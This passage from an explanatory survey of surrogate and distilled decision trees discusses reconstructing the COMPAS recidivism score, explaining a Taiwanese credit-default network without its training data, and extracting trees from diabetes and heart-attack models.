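The title *Distill-and-Compare* describes a search for patterns in the scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried instead to recover part of the formula. They started from the company's guide for practitioners, which gives an equation for the violent crime score without the values of the weights. With the weights numbered, it reads:

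raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, each summarising several items from the questionnaire or the criminal record. A similar equation, with different subscales, gives the score for crime in general. The software then converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10.

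Only the two age terms can lower the score. Someone whose first arrest is the current one, and who has the lowest value on every subscale, should therefore have the lowest possible raw score for their age. If the data contains such a person at nearly every age, the lower edge of a plot of raw score against age depends only on age. Under the equation, that edge should be a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found that it bends, falling steeply among young adults and more slowly at older ages.

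Their estimate for the general score falls by 0.056 per year of age until about 33, by 0.033 per year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. The table shows this estimate beside the three age groups in ProPublica's regression.

| Age | Estimated age term, general raw score | Age group in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.30 | Under 25 |
| 27 | −1.69 | 25 to 45 |
| 33 | −2.03 | 25 to 45 |
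| 45 | −2.45 | 25 to 45 |
| 60 | −2.79 | Over 45 |

At the time of their assessment, the median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The regression treats these ages as the same, but the estimated formula gives a 27-year-old 0.34 points more than a 33-year-old. A regression that includes race but does not account for this difference in age can attribute some of its effect on the score to race. A surrogate of the wrong form can therefore misrepresent how a score works, even when its makers have recorded everyone's age correctly.

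Prison reform researchers have relied on a surrogate with a related weakness. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports that law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin attributed roughly 60% of the violent crime score to age. Rudin and colleagues object that this analysis used only linear models. The 60% figure may be inaccurate, but age also appears to matter a great deal in Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction.

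### Whether the score depends on race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age term from the general score, then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562, and that of the best method, boosted trees, from 0.521 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica was wrong to infer otherwise.

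A small improvement in accuracy can still correspond to a noticeable gap between groups, though. If two groups were the same size and race was unrelated to the other features, an average gap of about 0.22 points would produce the linear model's improvement. Being four years younger adds the same amount in the estimated formula. This calculation is rough, but it shows that scores could still differ by race enough to matter to a defendant.

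Part of the disagreement is about what "depends on race" means. Rudin and colleagues want to know whether the formula uses race or close substitutes for it. Tan and colleagues include race in their surrogate whether or not COMPAS uses it, because they want to see whether black defendants receive higher scores than white defendants with the same available records. The formula could produce such a gap without using race, for example through questions about work and education. The gap would show how COMPAS behaves, but not which term in the formula caused it.

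Differences in error rates are also inconclusive, because age alone can produce a gap between racial groups. ProPublica found that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger, using no other information. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, who were younger on average. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large.

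### What the missing features do to a surrogate

Rudin and colleagues think that *Distill-and-Compare* probably used the right form, because COMPAS itself appears to be additive. They object that *Distill-and-Compare* lacked most of the questionnaire. They compared the documentation with the records they could find, including extra ones from the county clerk. They could calculate all four items on the criminal involvement subscale and eight of the nine on history of violence, but none of the 12 on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

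Suppose a secret score adds 2 points for being unemployed, and half of 20-year-olds are unemployed but only a tenth of 50-year-olds. Unemployment then adds an average of 1 point to 20-year-olds' scores and 0.2 points to 50-year-olds'. A surrogate model that includes age but not employment will give 20-year-olds 0.8 more points than 50-year-olds because of their age, even if the secret formula ignores age.

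This may explain a conflict between the two studies. In the estimated formula, the age term is highest for the youngest defendants, while the surrogate in *Distill-and-Compare* assigned low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds. Perhaps these defendants had low values on the subscales that nobody could measure. Both results could then be correct, since the first describes only the age term and the second describes the scores that very young people actually received.

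Looking only at the lower edge avoids much of this problem, because the missing subscales should add nothing to the scores of people there. But Rudin and colleagues fitted the general age term to only 100 people and the violent one to only 92, after removing a handful whose ages looked wrong. They also had to assume that people with the lowest values on the unmeasured subscales exist at most ages. They acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their reconstruction.

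Rudin and colleagues' analysis of criminal history shows how easily an outsider can go wrong. They first reported that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of prior offences in *Distill-and-Compare*. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated part of the work with arrests, they found a clearer lower edge, and they now think cleaner data might reveal the effect of criminal history.

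An outsider can still find scores that look like mistakes. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records and low scores for violent crime, including one with 22 arrests, 40 charges and a score of 1. Missing features could explain a surprisingly high score but not a surprisingly low one, because every subscale can only add to the total. Some of these cases may come from scores matched to the wrong criminal records, and others from errors in the information officials entered.

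Glenn Rodríguez found an error of that kind in his COMPAS form after being denied parole. He could not get the decision changed, because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score. A surrogate that is typically off by two points would have helped him little. He needed someone to rerun COMPAS with the correct answer.

### What the company has disclosed since

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a January 2018 article, equivant denied that the risk score uses 137 inputs, a number critics had taken from the questionnaire. The company said most of those items assess a person's needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violent crime score. The figures may differ because a subscale can count as one input or as many separate items.

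In a 2020 reply quoted by Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe described the equation in the practitioners' guide as "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This suggests that Rudin and colleagues were right that the age term is nonlinear. They also report the company's claim that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small number of transformed features. If so, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated to follow. A random forest surrogate reproduced the scores little better than a linear one did, which also suggests that the model is fairly simple.

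Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) similarly describes a separate COMPAS scale for defendants awaiting trial as a weighted sum of risk factors. These include drug abuse, employment and time in the current community, but the factsheet does not give the weights.

The company also said in 2020 that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. A public records request casts some doubt on this. Lipton (2019), in *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, asked New York State's criminal justice agency for the algorithm or code and for any input data. After more than a year, the agency replied that it had no such records. It may not have scored defendants itself, so other agencies in the state could still have the records. Even if an agency does have full access, that does not give the defendant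 access.

COMPAS remains in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines how well it works at a jail in New Mexico, where officials can use such assessments to decide on housing and security. According to Rudin and colleagues, in 2020 the company was trying to make its model public under a patent. If the formula is as short as the company claims, publishing it with its weights would let defendants recalculate their own scores, so they would no longer need a surrogate.

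## A credit-default network whose training data cannot be shared

The journalists who studied COMPAS had real people's scores and later arrests but could not run the model. A bank supervisor would face the opposite problem if a bank handed over its neural network but kept its clients' records private. The supervisor could run the network on any input and read every weight, but would have no records for training an interpretable model and wouldn't know what the bank's clients are like.

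*Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) simulates this situation with the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. Each record lists the client's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, and the repayment status, bill and amount paid for each of six months. A network uses these 23 facts to predict whether the client will default. The records are public, so the researchers could withhold them while they built an explanation and then use them to check it, which a supervisor could not do with secret records.

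The network is small, with one layer of 128 hidden units between the inputs and the prediction. The preprint *Explaining Neural Networks without Access to Training Data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2022) reports that it classified 78.3% of test clients correctly. About 77.9% of all clients paid, so a model that never predicted default would be almost as accurate. If the bank uses the network, a supervisor would still want to know what it does.

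### A tree fitted to invented clients

The usual way to explain a network without its training data is to generate synthetic clients and fit a decision tree to the network's predictions for them. Marton and colleagues generated 10,000 clients, drawing each feature from a randomly chosen distribution, and fitted a tree at most three levels deep. The tree matched the network's predictions for 82.7% of the synthetic clients but only 25.3% of the real ones.

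The tree's first test is whether the client paid more than 373,000 Taiwan dollars six months earlier. It predicts no default for everyone who did, but only 6 of the 30,000 real clients had paid that much. Of the others, 29,928 ended up in a single leaf that predicts default. Altogether, the tree predicted no default for seven real clients.

Such a split can still look useful on invented clients. The researchers rescale every fact to run from 0 to 1, so the largest payment on record becomes 1 and the great majority of real payments are much lower. Without information about this distribution, the sampling method scatters the invented payments widely. Many invented clients therefore make enormous payments, and a tree with only a few splits uses its first one to separate them from the rest.

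This tree did unusually badly by chance. When Marton and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the trees agreed with the network on an average of 69.2% of real clients, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. But even the better trees may have revealed little about the network. The first tree predicts default for almost every client and agrees with the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict default for about 25.3% of the test clients. A tree that always predicted "no default" would therefore agree with the network about 74.7% of the time.

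Ten trees fitted to invented clients drawn from a uniform distribution averaged 74.8%, almost exactly that score. Ten fitted to invented clients drawn from a normal distribution averaged 34.3%, about what we would expect if eight trees always answered "default" and two always answered "no default". These averages suggest that most trees gave nearly every real client the same answer, and that the distribution used to invent the clients determined which answer.

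### Why the supervisor cannot detect the failure

Let P be the distribution of real clients, Q the distribution of invented ones, and A the set of all possible inputs on which the tree and the network agree. Fidelity is the probability of landing in A, so it is P(A) for real clients and Q(A) for invented ones. The two can differ by as much as P and Q differ on any set of inputs:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ the largest value of |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets of inputs S

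The right-hand side is the total variation distance between P and Q. If it were 0.05, a fidelity of 82.7% on invented clients would guarantee at least 77.7% on real ones. Here the two fidelities differ by 57.4 percentage points, so the distance must be at least about 0.57. The supervisor can't calculate the distance without knowing P, which the bank has withheld.

More queries do not help, because they only make the estimate of Q(A) more precise. A supervisor who tested the tree on a new batch of invented clients would expect roughly 83% again. Marton and colleagues also fitted trees to more than 10,000 invented clients, but the trees' fidelity on real data did not noticeably improve.

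They conclude that nobody can identify such a mistake without the training data. That is a little too strong, because somebody who knows Taiwanese banking or has seen published summary statistics might recognise 373,000 dollars as an extraordinary monthly payment and distrust the tree. But this outside knowledge is partial information about P, and it would not give the supervisor a fidelity figure.

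The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues does not remove the difficulty either. It chooses new queries as its tree grows, but it starts by estimating the input distribution from real inputs.

### How an I-Net turns weights into a tree

Marton and colleagues' alternative is an Interpretation Net, or I-Net, a second neural network that takes the first network's weights as input and returns a decision tree. It never queries the network that it explains. The bank's data plays no part in its training, which has four steps:

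1. **Invent many datasets.** For each feature, the researchers pick one of five families of distribution at random: uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson. They draw two random settings for that family, sample some records from each, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. The first half of the records belongs to one class and the second half to the other. They discard datasets that a straight boundary could separate perfectly, because those problems are too easy.
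2. **Train a network on each dataset.** These networks have the same structure as the one that needs explaining. The researchers trained the I-Net on the weights of 9,000 of them.
3. **Train the I-Net.** It receives one network's weights as a long list of numbers and produces a tree. The researchers adjust the I-Net to make its trees agree better with the networks.
4. **Apply it to the bank's network.** The I-Net takes in that network's weights and produces a tree in one pass.

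For 23 facts, 128 hidden units and one output, the input list has 3,201 numbers. A full tree with three levels of tests has seven tests and eight leaves. For each test, the I-Net produces 23 numbers that determine which fact to use and 23 possible cut-offs. Each fact needs its own cut-off because a sensible one for age would make no sense for a credit limit. The I-Net also produces a probability for each leaf, which brings the total output to 330 numbers.

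The training loss compares each invented network f with the tree g that the I-Net produced from its weights. Let r(x) be the network's answer for record x, rounded to 0 or 1, and let g(x) be the tree's probability that the answer is 1:

loss = average of −[r(x) × log g(x) + (1 − r(x)) × log(1 − g(x))]

The average runs over all the invented networks and, for each network, over the records that trained it. (The published formula omits the minus sign, which is needed if the I-Net is to minimise the loss.) The choice of records matters because a tree lowers the loss by agreeing with its network where that network's training data lay, while disagreement in regions without such data does not increase the loss.

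Marton and colleagues hope the I-Net will learn to recognise from a network's weights which regions mattered. This is plausible, since training shapes a network most where it has data. In one demonstration with two features, many records were in a small corner of the plot, and much of the rest was empty. Trees fitted to invented points described the large empty region and missed the corner, and the best of them had a fidelity of 36.2%. The I-Net's tree separated the records in the corner and reached 99.8%. But the demonstration favoured the I-Net, because the data came from the same generator as the I-Net's training data.

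### Results on eight datasets

A harder test used eight public datasets, mostly from medicine and banking. For each, the researchers trained a network on real records, hid the records from both methods, and measured fidelity on test cases. The I-Net's trees averaged 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best sampling method, which chose distributions at random, as was done for the I-Net's training data.

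Neither the article nor its preprint reports the score of a tree that always gives the same answer, but it can be inferred from their tables. On the original Wisconsin breast cancer data, for example, ten surrogate trees fitted to different random samples all scored exactly 31.88%. Most likely, each tree gave every patient the same answer, in which case the opposite answer would score 68.12%. The table below shows the constant-answer scores inferred this way. The "best sampling" column uses the best of three sampling methods for each dataset, a choice that requires the real data.

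| Dataset | Constant answer (inferred) | Best sampling | I-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival | 60.7 | 86.3 | 95.5 |
| Medical insurance costs | – | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin original | 68.1 | 83.6 | 97.1 |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin diagnostic | 71.4 | 56.4 | 80.4 |
| Heart disease | 60.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 84.7 | 71.9 | 84.7 |
| House loans | 86.9 | 96.9 | 100.0 |
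| Credit card default | 74.7 | 74.8 | 75.8 |

On the seven datasets where the inference is possible, the constant answer averages 72.4%, the sampling method with the best overall mean averages 71.1%, and the I-Net averages 86.7%. That sampling method therefore does slightly worse than no explanation. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling, because a supervisor without data might not know which constant answer to choose. In lending it would be easy to guess that most clients pay, but for a breast cancer test the more common answer depends on who gets tested.

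The I-Net's advantage varies widely. On the original Wisconsin data, its tree agreed with the network on 67 of 69 test patients, compared with 47 for the constant answer. For cervical cancer, it did no better than the constant answer. The test sets are small, with only 30 patients for heart disease, and the results cover one network per dataset.

### What the credit card tree explains

On the credit card data, the I-Net's tree agreed with the network on 75.8% of the 3,000 test clients. Always answering "no default" would have matched the network on 32 fewer clients, a difference of about one percentage point.

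The tree is easy to read. It predicts default if the client was at least three months behind on the previous month's payment, and no default otherwise. Its remaining tests change the estimated probability but not whether it predicts default.

Marton and colleagues consider this rule reasonable and support it with the real records. About 78% of all clients avoided default, but only 29% of those who met the tree's condition did. This is good evidence that long payment delays predict actual defaults. To show that the network relies on those delays, the researchers would need to compare the rule with the network's predictions, where it does much worse. The proportions in the article imply that at most about 3% of clients meet the condition, whereas the network predicts default for about 25%. The tree must therefore miss more than four-fifths of the network's default predictions, which are the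 ones a refused client would ask about.

A more complicated surrogate, the soft decision tree, does better. Each of its tests combines all the facts into a weighted sum, which gives a probability of going left or right. With these trees, the I-Net reached 83.3% on the credit card network and averaged 92.1% over the eight datasets. But a soft tree with seven tests needs 161 weights for the 23 facts, which Marton and colleagues concede in the preprint makes it much harder to understand. In the first test they could pick out two influential facts, a recent repayment delay and the amount paid two months earlier, but the other 21 also affected the result.

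### The I-Net still depends on invented data

The I-Net avoids querying the bank's network on invented clients, but it is still trained on synthetic data. The team's first I-Nets, which produced polynomials instead of trees, were trained on uniformly distributed data. New I-Nets trained on data generated that way averaged 50.7% fidelity on the eight datasets, compared with 86.2% for those trained on the mixture of five distributions. On the original Wisconsin data, fidelity rose from 31.9% to 97.1%. The older method also created the classes differently, so the distributions may not account for the whole improvement.

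An I-Net will probably work well when the real records resemble some of the datasets it learned from. The supervisor cannot check whether they do, and cannot measure the finished tree's fidelity on real clients. From outside the bank, the supervisor could not tell a fidelity of 75.8% from one of 97.1%, whether the tree came from an I-Net or from sampling. The I-Net's results on other datasets offer some guidance, but they range from 73.3% to 100%.

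### Inventing more useful inputs

Patir, Singhal and colleagues (2020) keep the usual method but try to improve the invented inputs. In *Interpretability of Blackbox ML Models through Dataview Extraction and Shadow Model creation*, they use only inputs that the black box classifies with at least 70% confidence. Their algorithm starts with a random record and checks the black box's confidence. If the confidence is too low, it changes some of the features at random and tries again, changing fewer features each time. They then fit a tree to the records that pass. This needs only query access, as long as the black box returns its probabilities.

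The method works poorly with many features. In an experiment on shoppers' purchases with two classes, fidelity fell from 100% with 10 features to 52% with 75, about what random guessing would give if the classes were equally common. When the researchers trained a neural network to generate the inputs, fidelity was still about 72% with 75 features. But that training passes errors backwards through the black box, so it requires more than ordinary queries.

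The confidence threshold also has a more basic weakness, which is that a network can be very confident about a client who could never exist. *Deep Classifier Mimicry without Data Access* (Braun, Mundt and Kersting, 2023) shows on a toy problem that the most confidently classified inputs can lie far from the boundary between the classes. A student trained on them learned a straight boundary where the true one was curved.

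Their own method, CAKE, instead creates pairs of inputs that the teacher puts in different classes, then changes them to make the teacher's raw scores for the two more alike. This moves both inputs towards the boundary between the classes, and random noise spreads the pairs along it. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a student trained only on these inputs classified 78.9% of real photographs correctly, compared with 91.8% for the teacher. A student trained with an older method, which maximised the teacher's confidence, classified 30.0% correctly.

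Even CAKE works better with some information about what real inputs look like. In a smaller version of the experiment, adding a preference for images in which neighbouring pixels are similar raised accuracy from 42.5% to 71.0%. For the bank's network, comparable information would be the usual range of monthly payments.

Braun and colleagues argue that invented inputs need not resemble the original data as long as they cover the boundary. According to *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), another work on distillation without data, invented inputs should closely approximate the original distribution. Who is right probably depends on the student. CAKE's students are neural networks large enough to copy most of a complicated boundary. A tree with seven tests can copy only a small part of it, so the inputs must indicate which part matters. The I-Net experiments fit this explanation, since the best sampling method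 averaged 82.8% with soft trees and only 73.2% with ordinary ones.

*TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) is more recent and deals specifically with tables of records. It divides each feature into ranges that follow the teacher's decision boundaries, then generates queries that cover every pair of ranges evenly. In tests on four datasets with four types of teacher, its students agreed with the teacher more often than those of five competing methods in 14 of the 16 combinations. Even coverage should help a student learn how features interact, but it carries a familiar risk for a short surrogate tree, because a combination that six clients have counts as much as one that thousands have.

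Relying on query access alone can also be slow. *ZOPGA-KD* cites an earlier method that needed 4 billion queries, which would take about 46 days at a thousand queries a second. CAKE reduces the number of queries by using gradients, which show how a small change to each input would alter the teacher's scores. An ordinary prediction service does not provide gradients, but a supervisor with the network's weights can calculate them.

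### What else weight access makes possible

I-Nets need the network's weights, so they would be no use for a secret score like COMPAS. They also suit only small networks. An I-Net's input is a list of the weights, so it grows with the network, and an I-Net built for 23 facts and 128 hidden units can't accept a network of any other size. Rearranging the hidden units changes the order of the list without changing the network's predictions, so the I-Net has to learn that many different lists describe the same function. Marton and colleagues leave a better representation of the weights to future work.

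Somebody who has the weights could also convert the network into an exactly equivalent tree-like model. Each hidden unit in the credit card network outputs its weighted sum, or zero if the sum is negative. *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* explains how to rewrite such a network as a program of if-then-else branches and linear arithmetic, then turn the program into a structure like a decision tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) also converts networks into equivalent trees. An exact conversion has 100% fidelity on every distribution, so the supervisor would not need to know anything about the bank's clients.

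With 128 hidden units and 23 facts, the network can divide the input space into more than 10²⁵ regions, each with its own combination of active units and its own linear formula. A trained network may have far fewer regions, and the 30,000 clients can't occupy more than 30,000 of them. But without the records the supervisor doesn't know which ones they occupy, and even a few thousand formulas would be too many to read.

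If the bank is willing to cooperate, it could more simply fit a surrogate tree to the network's answers on its own clients and give the supervisor the tree and its fidelity. It could also test a tree that the supervisor had made. A single run on real clients would have exposed the flaw in the tree with the 373,000-dollar split. The supervisor would have to trust the bank's figures, and the bank would have to consider whether the tree revealed anything about individual clients.

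## Diabetes and heart-attack records: fitting a tree to patients or to a model of them

Unlike the supervisor in the credit card case, who had a model but no records, a hospital often has both, though it may have only a few hundred records. It can fit a decision tree directly to these records, or it can train a more complicated model on them and fit the tree to that model's predictions. In several experiments, the second method produced the more accurate tree, even though the complicated model was trained only on the same records.

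### Records and queries

An algorithm that fits a tree to patient records has a fixed set of labelled cases. If it starts with 400 patients and every test divides its group in half, each group has only 25 patients after four tests, and the algorithm must use those 25 to choose a fifth test. A model will label as many invented patients as an analyst submits, but those labels are predictions rather than recorded outcomes.

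*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) treats extracting rules from a network as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network. Craven and Shavlik's later algorithm, TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), builds a whole tree this way. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. When too few real cases reach that point in the tree, it generates artificial cases that would.

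In a study of 303 heart-disease records, a neural network classified 84.5% of test patients correctly. C4.5, a standard algorithm that fits a tree directly to the records, was right for 71.0%, and TREPAN's tree, fitted to the network, was right for 81.8%. Part of the gain came from tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold", which C4.5 does not use. But another algorithm that uses such tests, also fitted directly to the records, reached only 74.6%.

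TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. The relation between accuracy and fidelity given earlier implies that the two disagreed on about 18 of the 303 patients, and that the network was correct on about 13 of those. The tree was therefore less accurate than the network, though still more accurate than the trees fitted directly to the patients.

On three other datasets, TREPAN beat C4.5 by between 1.1 and 3.2 points. The gain was smallest on 20,000 DNA examples, where a tree has plenty of records to learn from. But it was only 1.6 points on 435 voting records, so a shortage of records doesn't fully explain the gains.

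### Extracting a tree from a diabetes forest

Bastani and colleagues applied their extraction algorithm to the records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider. Each record held 384 facts, mostly diagnoses and prescriptions. They trained a random forest on 404 of the patients to predict whether a patient's risk of type 2 diabetes was high or low. Then they extracted a tree as described at the start, by inventing patients for each leaf and labelling them with the forest.

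To invent plausible patients, the algorithm describes the training patients as a mixture of types. Type j makes up a share φⱼ of patients, and within a type each fact i follows a bell curve with mean μⱼᵢ and standard deviation σⱼᵢ. The tests above a leaf set a lower limit sᵢ and an upper limit tᵢ for each fact. For each invented patient, the algorithm picks a type with probability proportional to the weight below, then draws each fact from the part of its bell curve between the limits. After the forest labels these patients, the algorithm picks the test that most reduces the labels' impurity.

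weight of type j = φⱼ × the product over all facts i of [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)]

impurity of a group = 1 − (share labelled high risk)² − (share labelled low risk)²

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, so the weight measures how many patients of type j would pass every test on the way to the leaf. If the forest labels half of a group high risk, the group's impurity is 0.5. A test that divides the group into equal halves, one 80% high risk and the other 20%, leaves an impurity of 0.32 in each, a reduction of 0.18. The algorithm weights each leaf's reduction by how many patients reach that leaf, and always splits the leaf with the largest weighted reduction.

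The sampling step is the main improvement over an older method called born-again trees, which draws patients from the whole distribution and throws away those who don't reach the leaf. If one patient in 100 reaches a leaf, the older method throws away 99 of every 100 draws.

Bastani and colleagues prove that their trees settle down as the samples grow. Let T* be the tree that the procedure would grow with unlimited samples, T the tree it grows with n samples per split, and P the estimated distribution of patients. For any small ε and δ, some n is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

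Pr[ T(x) = T*(x) ] ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from P

The proof assumes that P is smooth and bounded and that no two tests tie for best. It does not show that T* is close to the forest. A tree of 31 nodes may be too small to approximate a forest that uses hundreds of facts, and more sampling cannot make the tree bigger. T* also depends on the 404 patients, because both the forest and P come from them.

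Convergence was slow in practice. The researchers extracted ten trees from the same forest and compared the tests at matching positions. With 2,000 samples, 52% of the tests were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees* that whether a tree's instability matters depends on what the tree is used for. If the tree is used to make decisions, it accurately describes how they are made, even if chance influenced its structure. If it is supposed to explain the forest, a second run ought to give the same explanation. Their method keeps generating cases at each split until another sample would very probably lead to the same choice. When two tests are almost equally good, this can take an enormous number of cases, so they set a cap and accept some instability.

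Bastani and colleagues' trees matched the diabetes forest better than trees from CART, a standard algorithm, at every size they tried. Their trees also did better on other datasets. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged. For a forest trained on only 97 prostate cancer records, their tree scored 0.900 and CART's scored 0.818. The gap was smaller for a forest trained on 569 breast cancer records, where the scores were 0.957 and 0.945.

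These comparisons don't show whether a hospital should fit its tree to patients or to a model, because neither tree was fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes the CART baseline as a tree fitted to the model's answers for the training patients. The other tree was also fitted to the model's answers, but these could include answers for new cases.

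The diabetes forest was also a poor source of knowledge about diabetes, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the real diagnoses. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and if the test group had the same share, calling everyone high risk would score 0.21. A tree that copied this forest perfectly would accurately explain a model that predicts diabetes badly.

### A pattern the physician did not believe

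The extracted tree did reveal a reason to worry about the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted low risk for those with any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and high risk for those with none. The pattern was statistically significant in both the records and the forest's predictions.

A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes risk. The physician guessed that patients who had them had seen a doctor in the past year, and that the doctor had recommended ways to avoid diabetes. The records support this guess but don't prove it. Among patients in the same age and cholesterol group, those with no earlier visit had a significantly higher risk than those with one, though one would expect people who visit doctors to be sicker. A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive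 care might withdraw that care from the people it was helping.

A ranking of important features would not have shown this. Across all patients, abdominal pain had almost no correlation with high risk (+0.008), but among older patients with high cholesterol the correlation was −0.098. None of the diagnoses in this part of the tree were among the forest's 40 most influential features.

A tree fitted directly to the patient records could have picked up the same pattern, since the records contain it. The pattern would have been just as visible and just as misleading about causes. Extracting a tree from the forest is more useful to a hospital that already relies on the forest, because a separately fitted tree might not include that branch.

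In another experiment, the researchers knew what was wrong with the model. They had trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and had mistakenly included the time until it returned as a feature. That feature appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the top split in six.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether readers could use such a tree. They questioned 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning about both the diabetes tree and a list of if-then rules extracted from the same forest, in random order. When asked which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the rules. The tree's answers were correct on all four questions that the researchers could check against the forest.

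### Distilling a tree from 50 samples

In *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Lu and Lee (2025) make the bolder claim that a tree distilled from a model can describe the data better than a tree fitted directly to the data. They first tested this on 50 points drawn from a complicated function of two variables that they had built themselves. They fitted an ordinary tree to the points, and they also fitted a random forest to the same points and distilled a tree from the forest. Over 100 repetitions, the median squared error against the true function was 20.32 for the ordinary tree and 12.14 for the distilled one.

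The forest had no extra information about the function. A single tree fitted to 50 points closely follows the chance variation in them. A forest averages many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the points, so much of that variation cancels out. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) describes this as the teacher, here the forest, removing noise from the outcomes. The student, here a single tree, then learns from the less noisy outcomes.

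Distillation can help with larger datasets too. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained soft trees, whose tests each combine all the inputs, to recognise handwritten digits. The trees did not need invented images, and learned from the true labels mixed with the network's probabilities, which show, for example, that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. The table lists their results alongside those from the other studies.

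| Data | Measure | Tree fitted to records | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 303 records (Craven and Shavlik) | Accuracy | 71.0% or 74.6% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Handwritten digits (Frosst and Hinton) | Accuracy | 94.5% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Printed letters (Frosst and Hinton) | Accuracy | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |
| Simulated function, 50 points (Lu and Lee) | Squared error | 20.32 | 12.14 | – |
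| Boston housing, 506 records (Lu and Lee) | Squared error | 24.9 | 14.9 | 10.9 |

In every row, the distilled tree does better than the tree fitted directly to the data but worse than its teacher. Some distilled trees are also too large for anyone to read. The soft tree for digits has 255 tests with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 in total.

### The heart-attack patients

Lu and Lee's medical example uses 481 people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. The teacher was a random survival forest, which predicts how soon patients are likely to die. The interpretable rival was a Cox model, in which each fact about a patient multiplies the risk of death by a fixed factor. Lu and Lee compared the models by the concordance index:

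C = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all comparable pairs

A pair of patients is comparable if the records show which of them died first. Someone still alive at the end of the study can be compared with someone who died earlier, but not with another survivor. The model ranks a pair correctly if it gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The index depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size, so doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

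The forest and the distilled tree both scored 0.797, and the Cox model scored 0.766. The tree ranked about three more pairs per hundred correctly than the Cox model. Each test group had only about 96 patients, so chance may account for some of the difference.

The comparison lacks a tree fitted directly to the patients, so nobody can tell whether distillation helped or whether any tree would have beaten the Cox model on these records. Lu and Lee also left out stronger interpretable models, such as an additive model with a curve for age. On the FICO data, an additive model came within a point of the best black box. Lu and Lee advise distilling a black box only if it predicts better than simple models, but the result of that test depends on which simple models one tries. In *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, Biehler, Guermazi and Starck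 (2022), who work for a French bank, also recommend always testing simpler alternatives.

### How much of the tree a person can read

The tree that scored 0.797 has a few tests at the top and large subtrees below them. Lu and Lee chose each top test by fitting it about 100 times on fresh invented cases and keeping the most frequent choice. An ordinary algorithm grows the subtrees to bring the predictions close to the forest's, and nobody is meant to read them.

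For the heart-attack patients, the five tests in the readable part account for 93.5% of the total improvement from the tree's splits. But the test for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, accounts for 84.1% alone, and doctors already knew that shock makes death more likely. The next test splits patients without shock at age 67.

However, five tests sort people into only six groups. If the tree stopped there, everyone in a group would have the same predicted risk, and each comparable pair within the group would count as a tie. The subtrees break these ties. Lu and Lee give the concordance index only for the whole tree, so the readable part alone may well score lower than the Cox model, which a person can read in full.

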